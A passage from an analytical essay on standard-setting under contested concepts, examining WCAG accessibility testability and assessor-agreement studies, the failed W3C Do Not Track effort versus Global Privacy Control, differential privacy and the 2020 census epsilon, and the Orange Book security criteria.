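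The Commission has been reluctant to use the power. The standards were already late when it replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, but it said it had no plans for common specifications at that stage and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

On 6 October 2026, the European Commission proposed a reform of European standard-setting as a whole. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and rules on when the Commission may use common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It would also allow the use of interim results and outside specifications under certain conditions. The Commission expects the average time for a standard to fall from six years to four. Standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small firms, civil society, academics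 and public authorities, and the public would get free access to standards developed under EU law.

The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. More open committees would meet many of Corporate Europe Observatory's complaints, and clearer rules might make the Commission more willing to write specifications itself. BEUC's request goes further because it would require legislators to choose between definitions of fairness before requesting a standard. They may have used broad wording in the AI Act partly because they could not agree on a definition.

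## Can assessors agree on a test while the concept is disputed? Web accessibility

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, published the first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in May 1999, while people still disagreed about what accessibility is. Later versions contain pass-or-fail criteria, and many governments require websites to meet them. Researchers have studied the criteria's reliability by counting how often assessors of the same pages agreed, and their validity by watching blind people use pages that met them. Few contested values have evidence on both.

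### From guidelines to law

WCAG 1.0 had 14 guidelines and 65 checkpoints. One checkpoint required a text equivalent for every image, so that a screen reader (software that reads pages aloud) could read it. Each checkpoint had one of three priorities. A page conformed at Level A if it met every Priority 1 checkpoint, at Level AA if it also met every Priority 2 checkpoint, and at Level AAA if it met all the checkpoints.

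WCAG 2.0, published in December 2008, kept the levels but replaced the checkpoints with "success criteria" that assessors were supposed to be able to test on any web technology. For example, one Level AA criterion requires ordinary text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background. W3C added more criteria in WCAG 2.1 (2018) and WCAG 2.2 (2023), and the latest version has 55 at Levels A and AA (de Vries, 2026, *How we want to make WCAG better*). WCAG 2 is a property standard because it specifies what a page must achieve, not how its owner must work.

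WCAG 1.0 soon became the basis for legislation in several countries. US federal agencies have had to meet WCAG 2.0 at Level AA since 2018. The European standard EN 301 549, which supports EU law on public-sector websites, incorporates the WCAG criteria. The European Accessibility Act, which covers many private businesses, took effect on 28 June 2025, as Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) notes. Courts have used WCAG even where no law refers to it. In a 2019 case against Domino's Pizza, a US appeals court held that a judge could order the company to comply with WCAG 2.0 if its website was found to violate disability law.

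### A feature of the page or of the person using it

In a mailing-list discussion, Gunnarsson (2012) described a blog page on which a screen reader user has to press the down arrow almost 80 times to reach the article. A user who knows how to jump to the main heading gets there almost at once, so it is unclear whether the first user's trouble comes from the page, the software or a lack of training.

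Cooper, Sloan and colleagues argue in *A challenge to web accessibility metrics and guidelines* that accessibility depends on political, social and other circumstances as well as technical ones, and so is not an intrinsic characteristic of a page. They conclude that legislation concerned only with the properties of pages can be inappropriate. Power, Freire and colleagues (2012) hold in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* that accessibility means disabled people can use the web, so every problem that stops them counts as an accessibility problem.

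Others count only the problems that put disabled people at a disadvantage. Léonie Watson, an accessibility specialist who took part in the same discussion as Gunnarsson, did not see why a slow page should be an accessibility problem, since it is slow for everyone. Power and colleagues reply that blind users rate the problems they share with sighted users as more severe. Yesilada, Brajnik and colleagues (2015) worried that such differences in definition were causing tension between groups, so for *Exploring perceptions of web accessibility* they surveyed more than 300 people interested in the subject.

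The WCAG drafters mostly treated accessibility as a feature of the page. This is practical, because a developer controls the page but not the visitor's software or skills. But the drafters could not leave the user out entirely. Under WCAG 2.0, a page may rely on a technology only if that technology works with users' assistive software, and W3C didn't specify which software or how many products. Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Conformance to WCAG 2.0* that if each country draws up its own list of assistive software, a page could count as accessible in one country and inaccessible in another.

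### The 80% rule

One WCAG 1.0 checkpoint told developers to use clear and simple language. Developers did not know how to comply, and many ignored it. Gian Sampson-Wild, who joined the WCAG working group in 2000, recalls in *Testability Costs Too Much* (A List Apart) that the group responded to complaints about such checkpoints by requiring criteria to be testable.

W3C (2005) defined two kinds of testability. A technique is machine testable if a known algorithm can determine "with complete reliability" whether a page uses it. It is reliably human testable if people can inspect it and "at least 80% of knowledgeable human evaluators would agree on the conclusion". In April 2004 the group voted on whether every success criterion had to be testable, and Sampson-Wild cast the only vote against.

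The definition required only that "it is believed" that 80% would agree, so the drafters did not have to measure agreement. In *Testability in WCAG 2.0*, WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, called the figure arbitrary and complained that there was essentially no way to tell whether a criterion met it. The drafters did discuss how a trial might work. In an exchange with Slatin, one suggested that evaluators work in isolation so that they would not influence each other.

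Even if every criterion passes the 80% test, assessors can disagree about most pages, because a page conforms only if it meets all the criteria for its level. Suppose a page meets all 25 Level A criteria in WCAG 2.0. Every assessor passes it on 20 of them, and 80% of assessors pass it on each of the other five. If the assessors' mistakes on those five are independent, only about 33% of assessors (0.8⁵) will find that the page conforms.

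### What the rule kept out

The group removed the checkpoint on clear and simple language in April 2004 because it was not testable. It had been the only top-priority checkpoint specifically for people with cognitive disabilities. WCAG 2.0 instead has a criterion for text that requires more than a lower secondary reading level, set at Level AAA, which few sites attempt. Assessors can check this more easily, but WebAIM objected that a fixed level is unrelated to who reads the site.

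The rule also affected criteria that stayed in. Sampson-Wild described a photograph under the heading "Business Migrants" on an Australian government site. Some colleagues wanted no text alternative because they thought the picture conveyed nothing. Others suggested "Guys chatting at work", and she recommended a sentence about opportunities for business migrants in Victoria. The working group replied that the criterion required only that alternative text be present, because its quality could not be measured. A reader of WebAIM's article gave a better answer, which was that assessors only need to agree on whether someone else's text is an acceptable equivalent, even if they would each write something different. The final criterion asks for text that serves an equivalent purpose, so assessors have to make that judgement.

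On 20 June 2006, Lisa Seeman, a member of the working group, filed a formal objection to the draft's claim to address learning difficulties and cognitive limitations (Seeman, 2006). She argued that the draft's criteria for understandable content largely ignored people with these disabilities. Other organisations had published more useful guidelines, but developers who believed the claim would "not know that they need to look further". She asked W3C to remove these disabilities from the list of those it supported and to promise further work, but not to abandon the 80% rule. Seeman (2016) recalled that almost 60 organisations and individuals signed the objection, although only working group members could formally object. The British Standards Institution had already made nearly the same complaint in a comment submitted by Keech (2006).

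Testability was not the only obstacle. In January 2006 Seeman had acknowledged that the group tried to include cognitive needs but could not balance them with rules suitable for every site. The critic Clark quotes an anonymous participant in later conference calls, who says the group's leaders argued that nobody could properly define people with cognitive disabilities and that there was too little research on how to help them. This participant clearly disliked how the leaders ran the calls. Still, a lack of research would be a good reason to leave a requirement out, and a better one than disagreement among assessors, which does not show that the requirement is useless to disabled people.

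W3C gave the objectors part of what they wanted. The published WCAG 2.0 warns that even Level AAA content will not be accessible to everyone, particularly in the cognitive, language and learning areas. WCAG 2.2 later added a few criteria that help people with cognitive disabilities, including one limiting login steps that depend on memory or puzzle-solving. An assessor can check a login page for such a step without deciding what "clear and simple" means, so at least some of the excluded needs became testable after more work.

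### How often assessors agreed

In *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (2012), Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper tested the 80% rule after W3C had published WCAG 2.0. They had 25 experienced evaluators independently audit four pages that differed in layout, complexity and support for accessibility. The evaluators almost never reached 80% agreement and averaged 70–75%, some of which they would have reached by guessing. About 29% of their judgements were wrong.

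Trained novices audited the same pages and agreed with each other as often as the experienced evaluators did, but their results were 6–13% less valid. A committee that measured only agreement would have seen no difference between the two groups. (Validity here means applying the WCAG criteria correctly, which is not the same as finding out whether disabled people can use the page.)

The same researchers had earlier reported slightly better results in *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* (2010), a study of 22 experts and 27 non-experts. About half the criteria reached 80% agreement. The experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were not real. The non-experts missed 49%, and 42% of the problems they reported were not real.

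Beginners did worse still in a one-week university course. In *On the testability of WCAG 2.0 for beginners* (2010), Alonso and colleagues report that students who checked one page against the 25 Level A criteria reached 80% agreement on only eight of them. On a longer course, 14 students who checked a different page reached 80% agreement on 17. The classes were small, and the second page may have been easier.

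The students on the first course even disagreed about whether the page declared its language, which an assessor can look up in the page's code. Alonso and colleagues blamed poor comprehension, missing knowledge and lack of effort. Low agreement therefore doesn't always mean that assessors hold different conceptions of a value, and training or clearer instructions may resolve some of the disagreement.

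Discussion also makes assessors more consistent, but pairs who confer may miss more problems than pairs who work separately. In *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations*, Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016) had 20 novices assess a page alone and then revise their results in pairs. Agreement rose by about 10%, and the share of true problems they found rose by 8%. The pairs still missed 35% of the problems, whereas in an earlier study the combined lists of two novices who worked separately missed only 22%. If the comparison holds, assessors who want to find as many problems as possible should work separately and combine their findings, even though they would look less consistent.

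Simon Harper, who co-wrote the 2012 study, wrote that missing the 80% target was not "the deal breaker it may seem", since evaluators agreed at around 70%. That level of agreement is reasonable for a developer who wants a list of things to fix, but less reassuring for a company whose legal position depends on which assessor it gets.

The working group could have discovered most of this before publication. A trial like the 2012 study, with 25 evaluators and four pages, would have added little work to the nine years the group spent on WCAG 2.0.

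### How much of accessibility the criteria covered

Power and colleagues studied the more important kind of validity by watching 32 blind people carry out tasks on 16 websites, such as booking concert tickets or finding information about council tax. Ten of them tried each site, thinking aloud and rating each problem they met. The researchers found a directly relevant WCAG 2.0 criterion for 50.4% of the 1,383 problems.

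| Problem | Times users met it | Covered by a WCAG 2.0 criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Content was on a page where users did not expect it | 99 | 0% |
| Content was missing from the page where users expected it | 88 | 0% |
| Page was too slow to load | 27 | 0% |
| Irrelevant content came before the content users wanted | 86 | 45% |
| Users could not make sense of the content | 65 | 68% |

Some of the covered problems (8.4% of all 1,383) occurred on pages that met the relevant criterion. For example, some sites provided a text description of a video, which is enough for Level A, but users wanted a spoken description that played along with the video.

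The 50.4% depends on what counts as accessibility. Andrew Kirkpatrick, who started the mailing-list discussion, agreed that these were problems for users but was not convinced that an accessibility standard should cover them. Six types of problem, including slow pages and broken links, had no relevant criterion. If all 256 cases of these are excluded as ordinary usability problems, WCAG 2.0's coverage rises only to 62%. The study also included only blind users, and coverage may well be lower for people with cognitive disabilities, whose needs the criteria largely left out.

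Power and colleagues also report that sites conforming to WCAG 2.0 did not have significantly fewer problems than other sites. This is weaker evidence against the standard than it may seem, because few sites conformed. They could find only one site at Level AA and one at Level AAA, and had only seven conforming sites even after counting three near misses. Users met an average of 59 problems on each of those seven sites and 108 on each of the other nine. The conforming sites may have been smaller or simpler, but the gap gives little reason to think that conformance makes no difference. Sites that violated more criteria also tended to give users more problems (a correlation of 0.54, excluding one extreme site).

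### Was an imperfect test worth having?

Critics of WCAG can fairly say that it failed its own reliability test, covered about half of the problems blind users had, and left out needs that were hard to test. Its defenders can reply that vague guidelines were worse. Legislators and judges could tell a company to comply with WCAG 2.0, but not with "use clear and simple language". Even WebAIM, which wanted the group to reconsider the 80% figure, thought that abandoning testability "would be a grave mistake".

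The defenders would have a stronger case if the web had clearly become more accessible. WebAIM scans the home pages of the top million websites each year with an automated tool. The share of these pages with at least one detectable WCAG failure fell from 97.8% in 2019 to 94.8% in 2025, then rose to 95.9% in 2026 (figures collected in Ott, *This still not for everyone*, 2026). The average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 over the last year (WebAIM, *Tolerating inaccessibility*, 2026).

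Part of this increase comes from pages getting bigger. The average page had 1,437 elements in 2026, 22.5% more than a year earlier (Priority Pixels, *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*, 2026). Errors per 100 elements fell from about 4.3 to 3.9, although a visitor still encounters more errors on each page. The scans cannot detect every failure, so a page without detected errors is not necessarily accessible (WebAIM, 2024). The scans also do not show what would have happened without WCAG.

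But they do suggest that disputes about the concept are not the main reason for the slow progress. Ott reports that the same six problems have accounted for most errors every year, and for 96% of them in the latest scan. They include low-contrast text and images with no text alternative. Software can find both, and almost nobody defends them. Developers break these rules despite a clear test, so a more reliable standard would not have helped much without better enforcement, tools or training.

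WCAG shows that a committee can write usable tests while the concept is still disputed, if it restricts the tests to things an assessor can observe. The committee makes agreement possible by choosing a narrower conception of accessibility, so the dispute continues over whatever it left out. The omission does little harm if users of the standard know about it. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Accessibility Conformance Report* on its online accessibility manual found no failures against 55 criteria and concluded that it was "unlikely" that anyone would face barriers. That may be true of a site made up mostly of headings and paragraphs, but meeting the criteria is not enough to show that it is true for people with cognitive disabilities.

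### How the WCAG 3 drafts treat testability

W3C now accepts much of the criticism. Its *Requirements for WCAG 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that the needs of people with low vision or cognitive disabilities often do not fit the true-or-false criteria of WCAG 2. It still asks for repeatable tests and for requirements with only one possible meaning, partly so that governments can adopt them into law. In a March explanatory note, W3C (2026) says that some tests will involve subjective judgement, as some in WCAG 2 already do.

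The WCAG 3 working draft of 10 September 2026 has a single level of conformance, which requires sites to meet every "core requirement". Digital Matters' *The September WCAG 3 Draft Proposes One Conformance Level Plus Reporting Tiers* (2026) describes two tiers below this level, for sites that are making progress, and three above it. The lower tiers depend on how serious a failure is, from physical harm to friction. 中村 (Nakamura, 2026), an engineer at the Japanese firm Mitsue-Links, welcomes the tiers but points out that the draft doesn't yet assign requirements to categories of harm.

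To reach the upper tiers, a site must meet supplemental requirements and make "assertions", which are public statements that an organisation followed a certain procedure. The organisation might state, for example, that it tested its captions with people who need them and fixed the problems they found. Assertions add part of a process standard to a property standard. They give organisations credit for work that could not count under WCAG 2, but W3C concedes that independent testers cannot verify the work behind an assertion. An assertion also cannot replace a core requirement.

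In TetraLogical's *WCAG 3* (2026), Watson doubts that a minimum level is good for accessibility. She compares it to the minimum payment on a credit card bill, which leads people to pay off about 70% less than they otherwise would. The comparison is suggestive, but most home pages do not even meet the existing minimum.

WCAG 3 needs several more years of work, according to W3C (2026). One of the draft's core requirements is that an image's text alternative convey an equivalent purpose. Assessors will therefore face the same question that Sampson-Wild's colleagues faced with the photograph of the business migrants. W3C has time to measure how often assessors agree before it publishes the standard.

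## Does drafting produce agreement? Online privacy

In *Privacy is an essentially contested concept* (2016), Mulligan, Koopman and Doty worked through Gallie's conditions and concluded that privacy is essentially contested, which they considered useful. In the nineteenth century, American lawyers argued for privacy as a right to be let alone. When computers began to hold records about everyone, people extended the concept to cover those records. If a committee had fixed the meaning of privacy in 1890, it would have left databases out.

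O'Hara (2018), in *Privacy*, doubts that privacy is a contested concept. If a country published most people's tax returns but some well-connected people kept theirs secret, the government could fix this unfairness by publishing every return or none. Nobody would fix unequal justice by treating everyone unjustly. O'Hara concludes that people argue about whether they have justice, but mostly agree on whether they have privacy and argue about whether they want it.

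Scholars still disagree about what privacy means. Solove (2026) defends an inclusive, evolving account against an "essentialist" one, and thinks the choice between them can decide whether the law protects privacy at all. The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield warns that if people must narrow privacy to make it operational, the result will be "conveniently narrow".

If O'Hara is right, a committee should find it fairly easy to say what its standard is about and harder to agree on how much to require. W3C, which had written testable criteria for accessibility, tried to write a standard for online privacy between 2011 and 2019. Its members disagreed over what the standard was about as well as how much it should require.

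### A simple signal

In 2007, ten consumer groups asked for a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the American Do Not Call list for telephone marketing. By 2011 the idea had become a browser setting. Users could ask websites not to track them by ticking a box, which made the browser add a short line to every request it sent.

Do Not Track was technically simple. Stanford CIS (2011) called the technical objections to it "largely a façade", because web protocols already let browsers add headers to their requests and Internet Explorer used at least eight of its own. But the signal didn't block anything. Doty (2020), in *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards*, describes it as "expressive rather than self-enforcing". Website operators could respond to it however they chose unless somebody defined what it required and gave them a reason to comply.

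W3C set up a working group to write two documents, one on how to send the signal and one on what it meant. The second caused most of the trouble. The first got as far as a Candidate Recommendation, a stage at which W3C invites developers to try out a specification, as The National Law Review's *Web Standards Group Releases Candidate Recommendation* reported.

### What counts as tracking

On 21 September 2011, the first day of its first meeting, the group opened a public issue titled *What is the definition of tracking?* (W3C, 2011). Some members thought tracking meant following everything a user does, including what a site records about its own visitors. Others thought it meant following a user from one company's site to another's.

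Suppose a woman reads an article about diabetes on a newspaper's website and then looks at shoes in an online shop. The newspaper records which articles she reads, and an advertising network with ads on both sites records both visits. The newspaper is tracking her only under the first definition, while the advertising network is tracking her under both.

Six months later, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2012) still listed three options for the definition of tracking. One covered data collected by companies the user had not chosen to deal with, and another covered following a user across several sites or across several visits to the same site. The third was to leave tracking undefined and just list what websites could and could not do. The draft's statement of goals came with a note that "it satisfies no one" and the open question "Why are we doing this?"

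The group had the same trouble with other words. A website was supposed to have more freedom to use its own visitors' data than an outside company, so the group needed to define where one company ends and another begins. If a search company owned a video site with a different name, some members wanted to treat the two as one party because of the shared ownership. Others wanted this to depend on whether an ordinary user would expect the two to share data.

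The group had already narrowed its subject from privacy to tracking, much as ISO and the IEC recommend doing with the word "safe", but the dispute then shifted to the meaning of "tracking".

### The advertisers leave

By the summer of 2013 the group had two rival texts, the chairs' June draft and one from the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which represented the main American advertising associations. According to HotHardware's *W3C Working Group Rejects Advertiser's Do Not Track Proposal*, the texts differed in how they defined tracking, de-identified data, and the collection and use of data. They also differed in how far they limited unique identifiers, the codes that let a company recognise the same browser again.

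In July the chairs rejected the DAA's text as "at odds with our chartered aims" (quoted in W3C's *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track*). Some industry representatives complained that the June draft was vague too, because it told companies to avoid unique identifiers if alternatives were "reasonably available" (reported in Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track*).

W3C then planned to poll the participants on how to continue. The advertising associations objected that the chairs were going ahead with their preferred option before the poll opened. Another option would have postponed the hard issues to a later version, but the associations said those issues were "at the heart of the standard itself".

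The DAA withdrew on 17 September 2013. In its letter, which appears in CDD's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3*, the DAA complained that after two years the group had not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent. Peter Swire, who had recently stepped down as co-chair, replied that he no longer saw "any workable path" to a standard that both sides would actively support.

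Three months later the group agreed to define tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across several distinct contexts and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A context was, roughly, the set of sites under one company's control. The newspaper could therefore keep its own records without tracking users, but the advertising network was tracking them.

W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* records that the group closed on 17 January 2019. The group explained in its final notice that too few companies had deployed the signal, or planned to, to justify further work.

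### An unclear concept or conflicting interests?

The DAA blamed the failure partly on unclear concepts. The Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), a consumer group that took part, called this "merely an excuse", arguing that the companies knew very well what their own tracking systems did.

Some evidence supported the DAA's view. The group spent years on basic terms, and some of the disagreements were between engineers. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) describes one about hashing, which replaces an identifier with a scrambled code. An expert from Yahoo thought hashing was enough to separate the data from a real person, but two academics thought it wasn't if somebody could still work out whose data it was. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) records a consensus that companies could scrub data enough that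 using it would no longer count as tracking, but the group could not agree on how much scrubbing was enough.

The two camps also disagreed about values, and more careful drafting would not have removed that disagreement. Consumer advocates objected to companies collecting the data at all, while the industry claimed a right to use data for many purposes.

But other evidence suggests that the group could have agreed on a definition if less money had depended on it. At a workshop in April 2011, before the group existed, participants hummed to show which of three definitions they preferred, and were fairly evenly divided. One definition covered all tracking, one covered only tracking for targeted advertising, and the third was a compromise, broad but with exceptions. When the organisers asked which definitions were unacceptable as a starting point, people objected to the first two but not to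 the compromise.

Both definitions on the group's 2011 list also covered the advertising network in the example, so it was a clear case. But advertising networks stood to lose the most from the standard, and the hardest bargaining was over what they could still do when a user had said no. They wanted to keep detailed browsing records to detect fraud and to prove that they had delivered the ads, and to keep them for up to seven years for accounting.

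The best evidence for conflicting interests is that the parties' positions changed when nothing about the concept had. In June 2012 the group agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default. Microsoft announced that August that Internet Explorer would do so anyway. Advertisers had been willing to negotiate over a setting that few people would switch on. They were much less willing once a browser with over half of the desktop market was going to switch it on for everyone. (They also had a principled complaint, since a signal sent by default doesn't show what the user wants.)

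Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher in the group, told Tene and Hughes that privacy advocates suddenly made concessions when Microsoft's decision threatened the talks. The advertising industry hinted at concessions when browser makers seemed likely to block its tracking technology. Microsoft's plans may affect a person's bargaining position but should not affect their view of what "tracking" means.

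The industry also lost nothing by delaying, because no law would apply if the talks failed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part early on, said that the prospect of legislation brought advertisers into the talks. When no law came, he said, the long negotiations gave "the illusion of a voluntary self-regulatory process" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *How the tragic death of Do Not Track ruined the web*). Mayer and Narayanan both favoured stronger privacy rules, and Tene and Hughes interviewed only six people, so their accounts of the industry's motives call for some caution. Some industry participants said they worried less about privacy advocates than about competitors who might use the standard against them, which is also a conflict of interests.

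Unclear concepts slowed the group down, but conflicting interests better explain why the definition it finally adopted made so little difference. W3C had already run into this problem with P3P, a privacy standard it published in 2002 that let websites describe their privacy policies in a form browsers could read. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of websites published bogus policies to get past the browser's cookie blocking.

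Drafting did bring the disagreements into the open. Mayer thought the group was "very good at discussion" and at showing how far apart its members were. By March 2014 it had held 105 teleconferences, most of them 90 minutes long, and eight in-person meetings, which was enough for members to learn one another's positions. Opposing sides can sometimes accept a clause for different reasons, but the advertisers had no reason of their own to accept one that cost them money and gave them nothing in return.

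### A similar signal with a law behind it

Legislators can give companies a reason to comply, but only if the law requires more than disclosure. From 2014, California required websites to state how they responded to Do Not Track, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to PPC Land. A website could satisfy this law by saying that it ignored the signal.

LinkedIn made such an announcement, and consumer organisations in Germany sued. In August 2023 a Berlin court ruled that the announcement misled users, because EU data protection law lets people object by automated means to the use of their data. The court barred the announcement but did not order LinkedIn to honour the signal, and LinkedIn appealed.

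Global Privacy Control (GPC), which appeared in 2020, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. In both, the browser adds a short line to each request, but with GPC, the law defines what that line means. Californians have the right to tell a business not to sell or share their personal information, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a request to stop. "Sharing" here means passing data to another company for advertising based on what people do across different businesses' websites. The newspaper in the example may keep its own record of what the woman reads, but it must stop passing that record to the advertising network for this purpose.

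California thus chose something close to the cross-site definition that W3C's group had argued about for two years. Voters approved the rule on sharing in a 2020 ballot measure, so the rule also had the public mandate that critics say standards committees lack.

The signal's legal force has grown since then. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's claims that it had, among other things, ignored GPC. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint investigation of businesses that seemed not to honour it. By January 2026, about a dozen states required businesses covered by their privacy laws to respect such opt-out signals. A law that California passed in October 2025 requires browsers, from 1 January 2027, to offer users a setting to send one.

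Regulators have also dealt with the question of defaults, which badly damaged Do Not Track. Colorado's rules reject a signal that a pre-installed browser sends by default, but accept one from a browser that the user installed because its maker advertises privacy protection. Advertisers and privacy advocates may both dislike this rule, but neither can block it by withdrawing from negotiations.

GPC came almost a decade after Do Not Track, when the public knew more about online advertising, so the law may not explain the whole difference. The technology hardly changed and does not explain it. The law also did not settle what privacy is. GPC does little for someone who thinks a newspaper should not record her reading at all, and a business can usually ignore it in a state without a suitable law.

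### A formal definition: differential privacy

Researchers have also tried to avoid the vagueness of "privacy" by defining one conception of it mathematically. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is meant to let organisations publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. An organisation adds random noise to its results so that they reveal little about whether a particular person's data was included, or what it was.

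Let *M* be the procedure that produces the results, and let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Here exp(ε) is 2.718… raised to the power ε (epsilon). Epsilon limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. If it is 0, no one's data make any difference, so the results are useless. If it is 1, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

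For example, suppose an app asks people whether they have ever used illegal drugs. It reports each person's true answer with a probability of 73.1% and the opposite answer with a probability of 26.9%. A reported "yes" is 2.7 times as likely from someone who has used drugs as from someone who hasn't, so epsilon is 1. Someone who thought a particular person was 50% likely to have used drugs should put the chance at no more than about 73% after seeing that person's reported "yes".

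The survey still works. If 300 people have used drugs, the app will report about 408 "yes" answers, 219 of them from drug users and 188 from others (the parts are rounded). An analyst who knows how often the app reverses answers can work back to about 300, with a typical error of about 30 people. Other values of epsilon give different results:

| Epsilon | Greatest ratio between the two probabilities | How often the app reports the true answer | Typical error, in people |
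|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 316 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 95.3% | 7 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.2 |

The researcher can calculate this table, but the mathematics doesn't determine which row to choose. An epsilon of 0.1 protects respondents very well but makes the survey nearly worthless, while an epsilon of 10 makes the survey almost exact but gives respondents almost no protection. A drug user and a public health official could accept every number in the table and still choose different rows.

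The definition also covers only one conception of privacy. A company could collect everyone's browsing history without asking, use *M* to publish only noisy totals, and satisfy differential privacy while doing what Do Not Track was supposed to stop. *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning* similarly distinguishes the understanding of privacy common in data science from those in law and social science, where people have long disputed the limits of privacy.

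### Who chose epsilon for the US census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the 2020 census data that states use to draw voting districts. A committee of senior Bureau officials chose epsilon. In April 2021 the Bureau released trial data with a total epsilon of 12.2. People who relied on census data wanted more accuracy, and in June the committee settled on 19.61. That total is the sum of 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing, because epsilons add up when an organisation publishes several sets of results.

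Because epsilon is an exponent, this seemingly modest change raised the limit on the ratio from about 200,000 to about 330 million. These are worst-case limits, and the Bureau divided the total among many tables, so the protection for any single answer was much stronger than they imply. The Bureau also used a slightly looser version of the definition, which allows a tiny probability that the limit fails. Still, an ordinary citizen could hardly tell from the number 19.61 whether the Bureau had protected her answers well.

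Critics attacked the decision from both sides. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method, arguing that the noise would distort its districts, but a federal court refused to block it. Some privacy researchers thought that such a large epsilon guaranteed very little privacy. People also still disagreed about what privacy meant. The demographer Steven Ruggles and his colleagues argued that census law forbids the Bureau to reveal who a respondent is, and that differential privacy goes well beyond this. But much of the dispute was now about how large epsilon should be, and people could at least calculate how much each choice would reduce accuracy.

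In SP 800-226, its March 2025 guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy, NIST tells evaluators to look at both epsilon and the "unit of privacy", meaning whether the guarantee protects everything about a person or only part of it, such as one day's data. The unit can matter as much as epsilon. If an app promises an epsilon of 1 for each day, the limit for a user's whole month could be as high as 30, which allows a ratio of about 10 trillion.

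NIST explained how to check a claim of differential privacy and left the maximum acceptable epsilon to whoever runs or regulates the system. A company can therefore call its product "differentially private" with an epsilon of 0.1 or 50, and either claim would be mathematically correct. To compare two such products, a buyer needs to ask for each one's epsilon and unit of privacy, then decide how much protection is enough.

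## Can an early standard be corrected? Computer security

Advocates of writing standards early expect the first version to contain mistakes and plan to fix them later. Several computer security standards turned out to be wrong, and some took much longer to correct than others. The US Defense Department's method of evaluating secure computers, introduced in 1983, lasted in some form until 2014. NIST reversed its 2004 password advice after 13 years. HAWK's designers withdrew it as a candidate for a digital signature standard in July 2026, one day after researchers published an attack on it.

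### The Orange Book's conception of security

In the late 1960s, US military organisations began to use computers that many people could share at once. The Air Force's airlift command, for example, wanted to let people without security clearance use a machine that occasionally held classified missions. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, traces the Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria back to requests like this one. The department published the criteria in August 1983, in an orange cover. Government evaluators examined commercial products for free and gave each one a class.

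| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (for products that failed) | – |
| C1 | Users can keep other users out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Files carry security labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | The rules cover the whole system, and designers look for indirect leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A small, separately protected core enforces the rules | 5 |
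| A1 | Designers prove mathematically that the design follows the rules | 4 |

The counts include new versions of products that had already passed.

The rules that begin at B1 came from the military classification system. Every file has a label, such as Secret, and every user has a clearance. A program working for someone with Top Secret clearance cannot write to a file that people with only Secret clearance can read, because a malicious program could otherwise copy Top Secret information into it. The indirect leaks at B2 are subtler. For example, one program might signal to another by repeatedly filling and freeing disk space.

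The criteria therefore treated security mainly as keeping information from unauthorised readers. Schaefer helped to write the criteria and was chief scientist of the centre that applied them. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, he recalls that banks cared far more about somebody altering a transaction than about somebody reading it. Some defence agencies also complained that the criteria didn't explicitly require protection against attacks that make a system unusable.

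### Why few products reached the top classes

The drafters expected vendors to start at C2 and work their way up. They called B1 "training wheels". But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security product that year because too few customers wanted it.

Lipner attributes the shortage mainly to weak demand. Commercial customers did not need the label-based rules and would not use them. Military users had trouble with them too. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried the rules on a military email system, it found the system almost unusable. The drafters had some warning. Schaefer had worked on ADEPT-50, an earlier system used in the Pentagon, which gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session. Users would save a file and then find they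 could not open it again.

Schaefer puts more of the blame on the evaluations. Evaluators had to decide what ambiguous requirements meant, and each decision took weeks, months or even years. The decisions tended to add to the requirements vendors had to meet. When evaluators asked the people who had written the criteria what a term meant, they often disagreed. Some vendors gave up because their hardware had become obsolete before the evaluation ended. Although the evaluation was free, vendors had to hire staff or contractors to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own developers did not use.

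Later events give more support to Lipner's explanation. In 1987 the government required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations rose from three in 1989 to 17 in 1994, so slow evaluations did not keep vendors away once there were buyers. The two problems also made each other worse. A procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require B2 because Multics was then the only B2 product available, and the refusal gave other vendors less reason to build one.

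### How the Orange Book's mistakes were corrected

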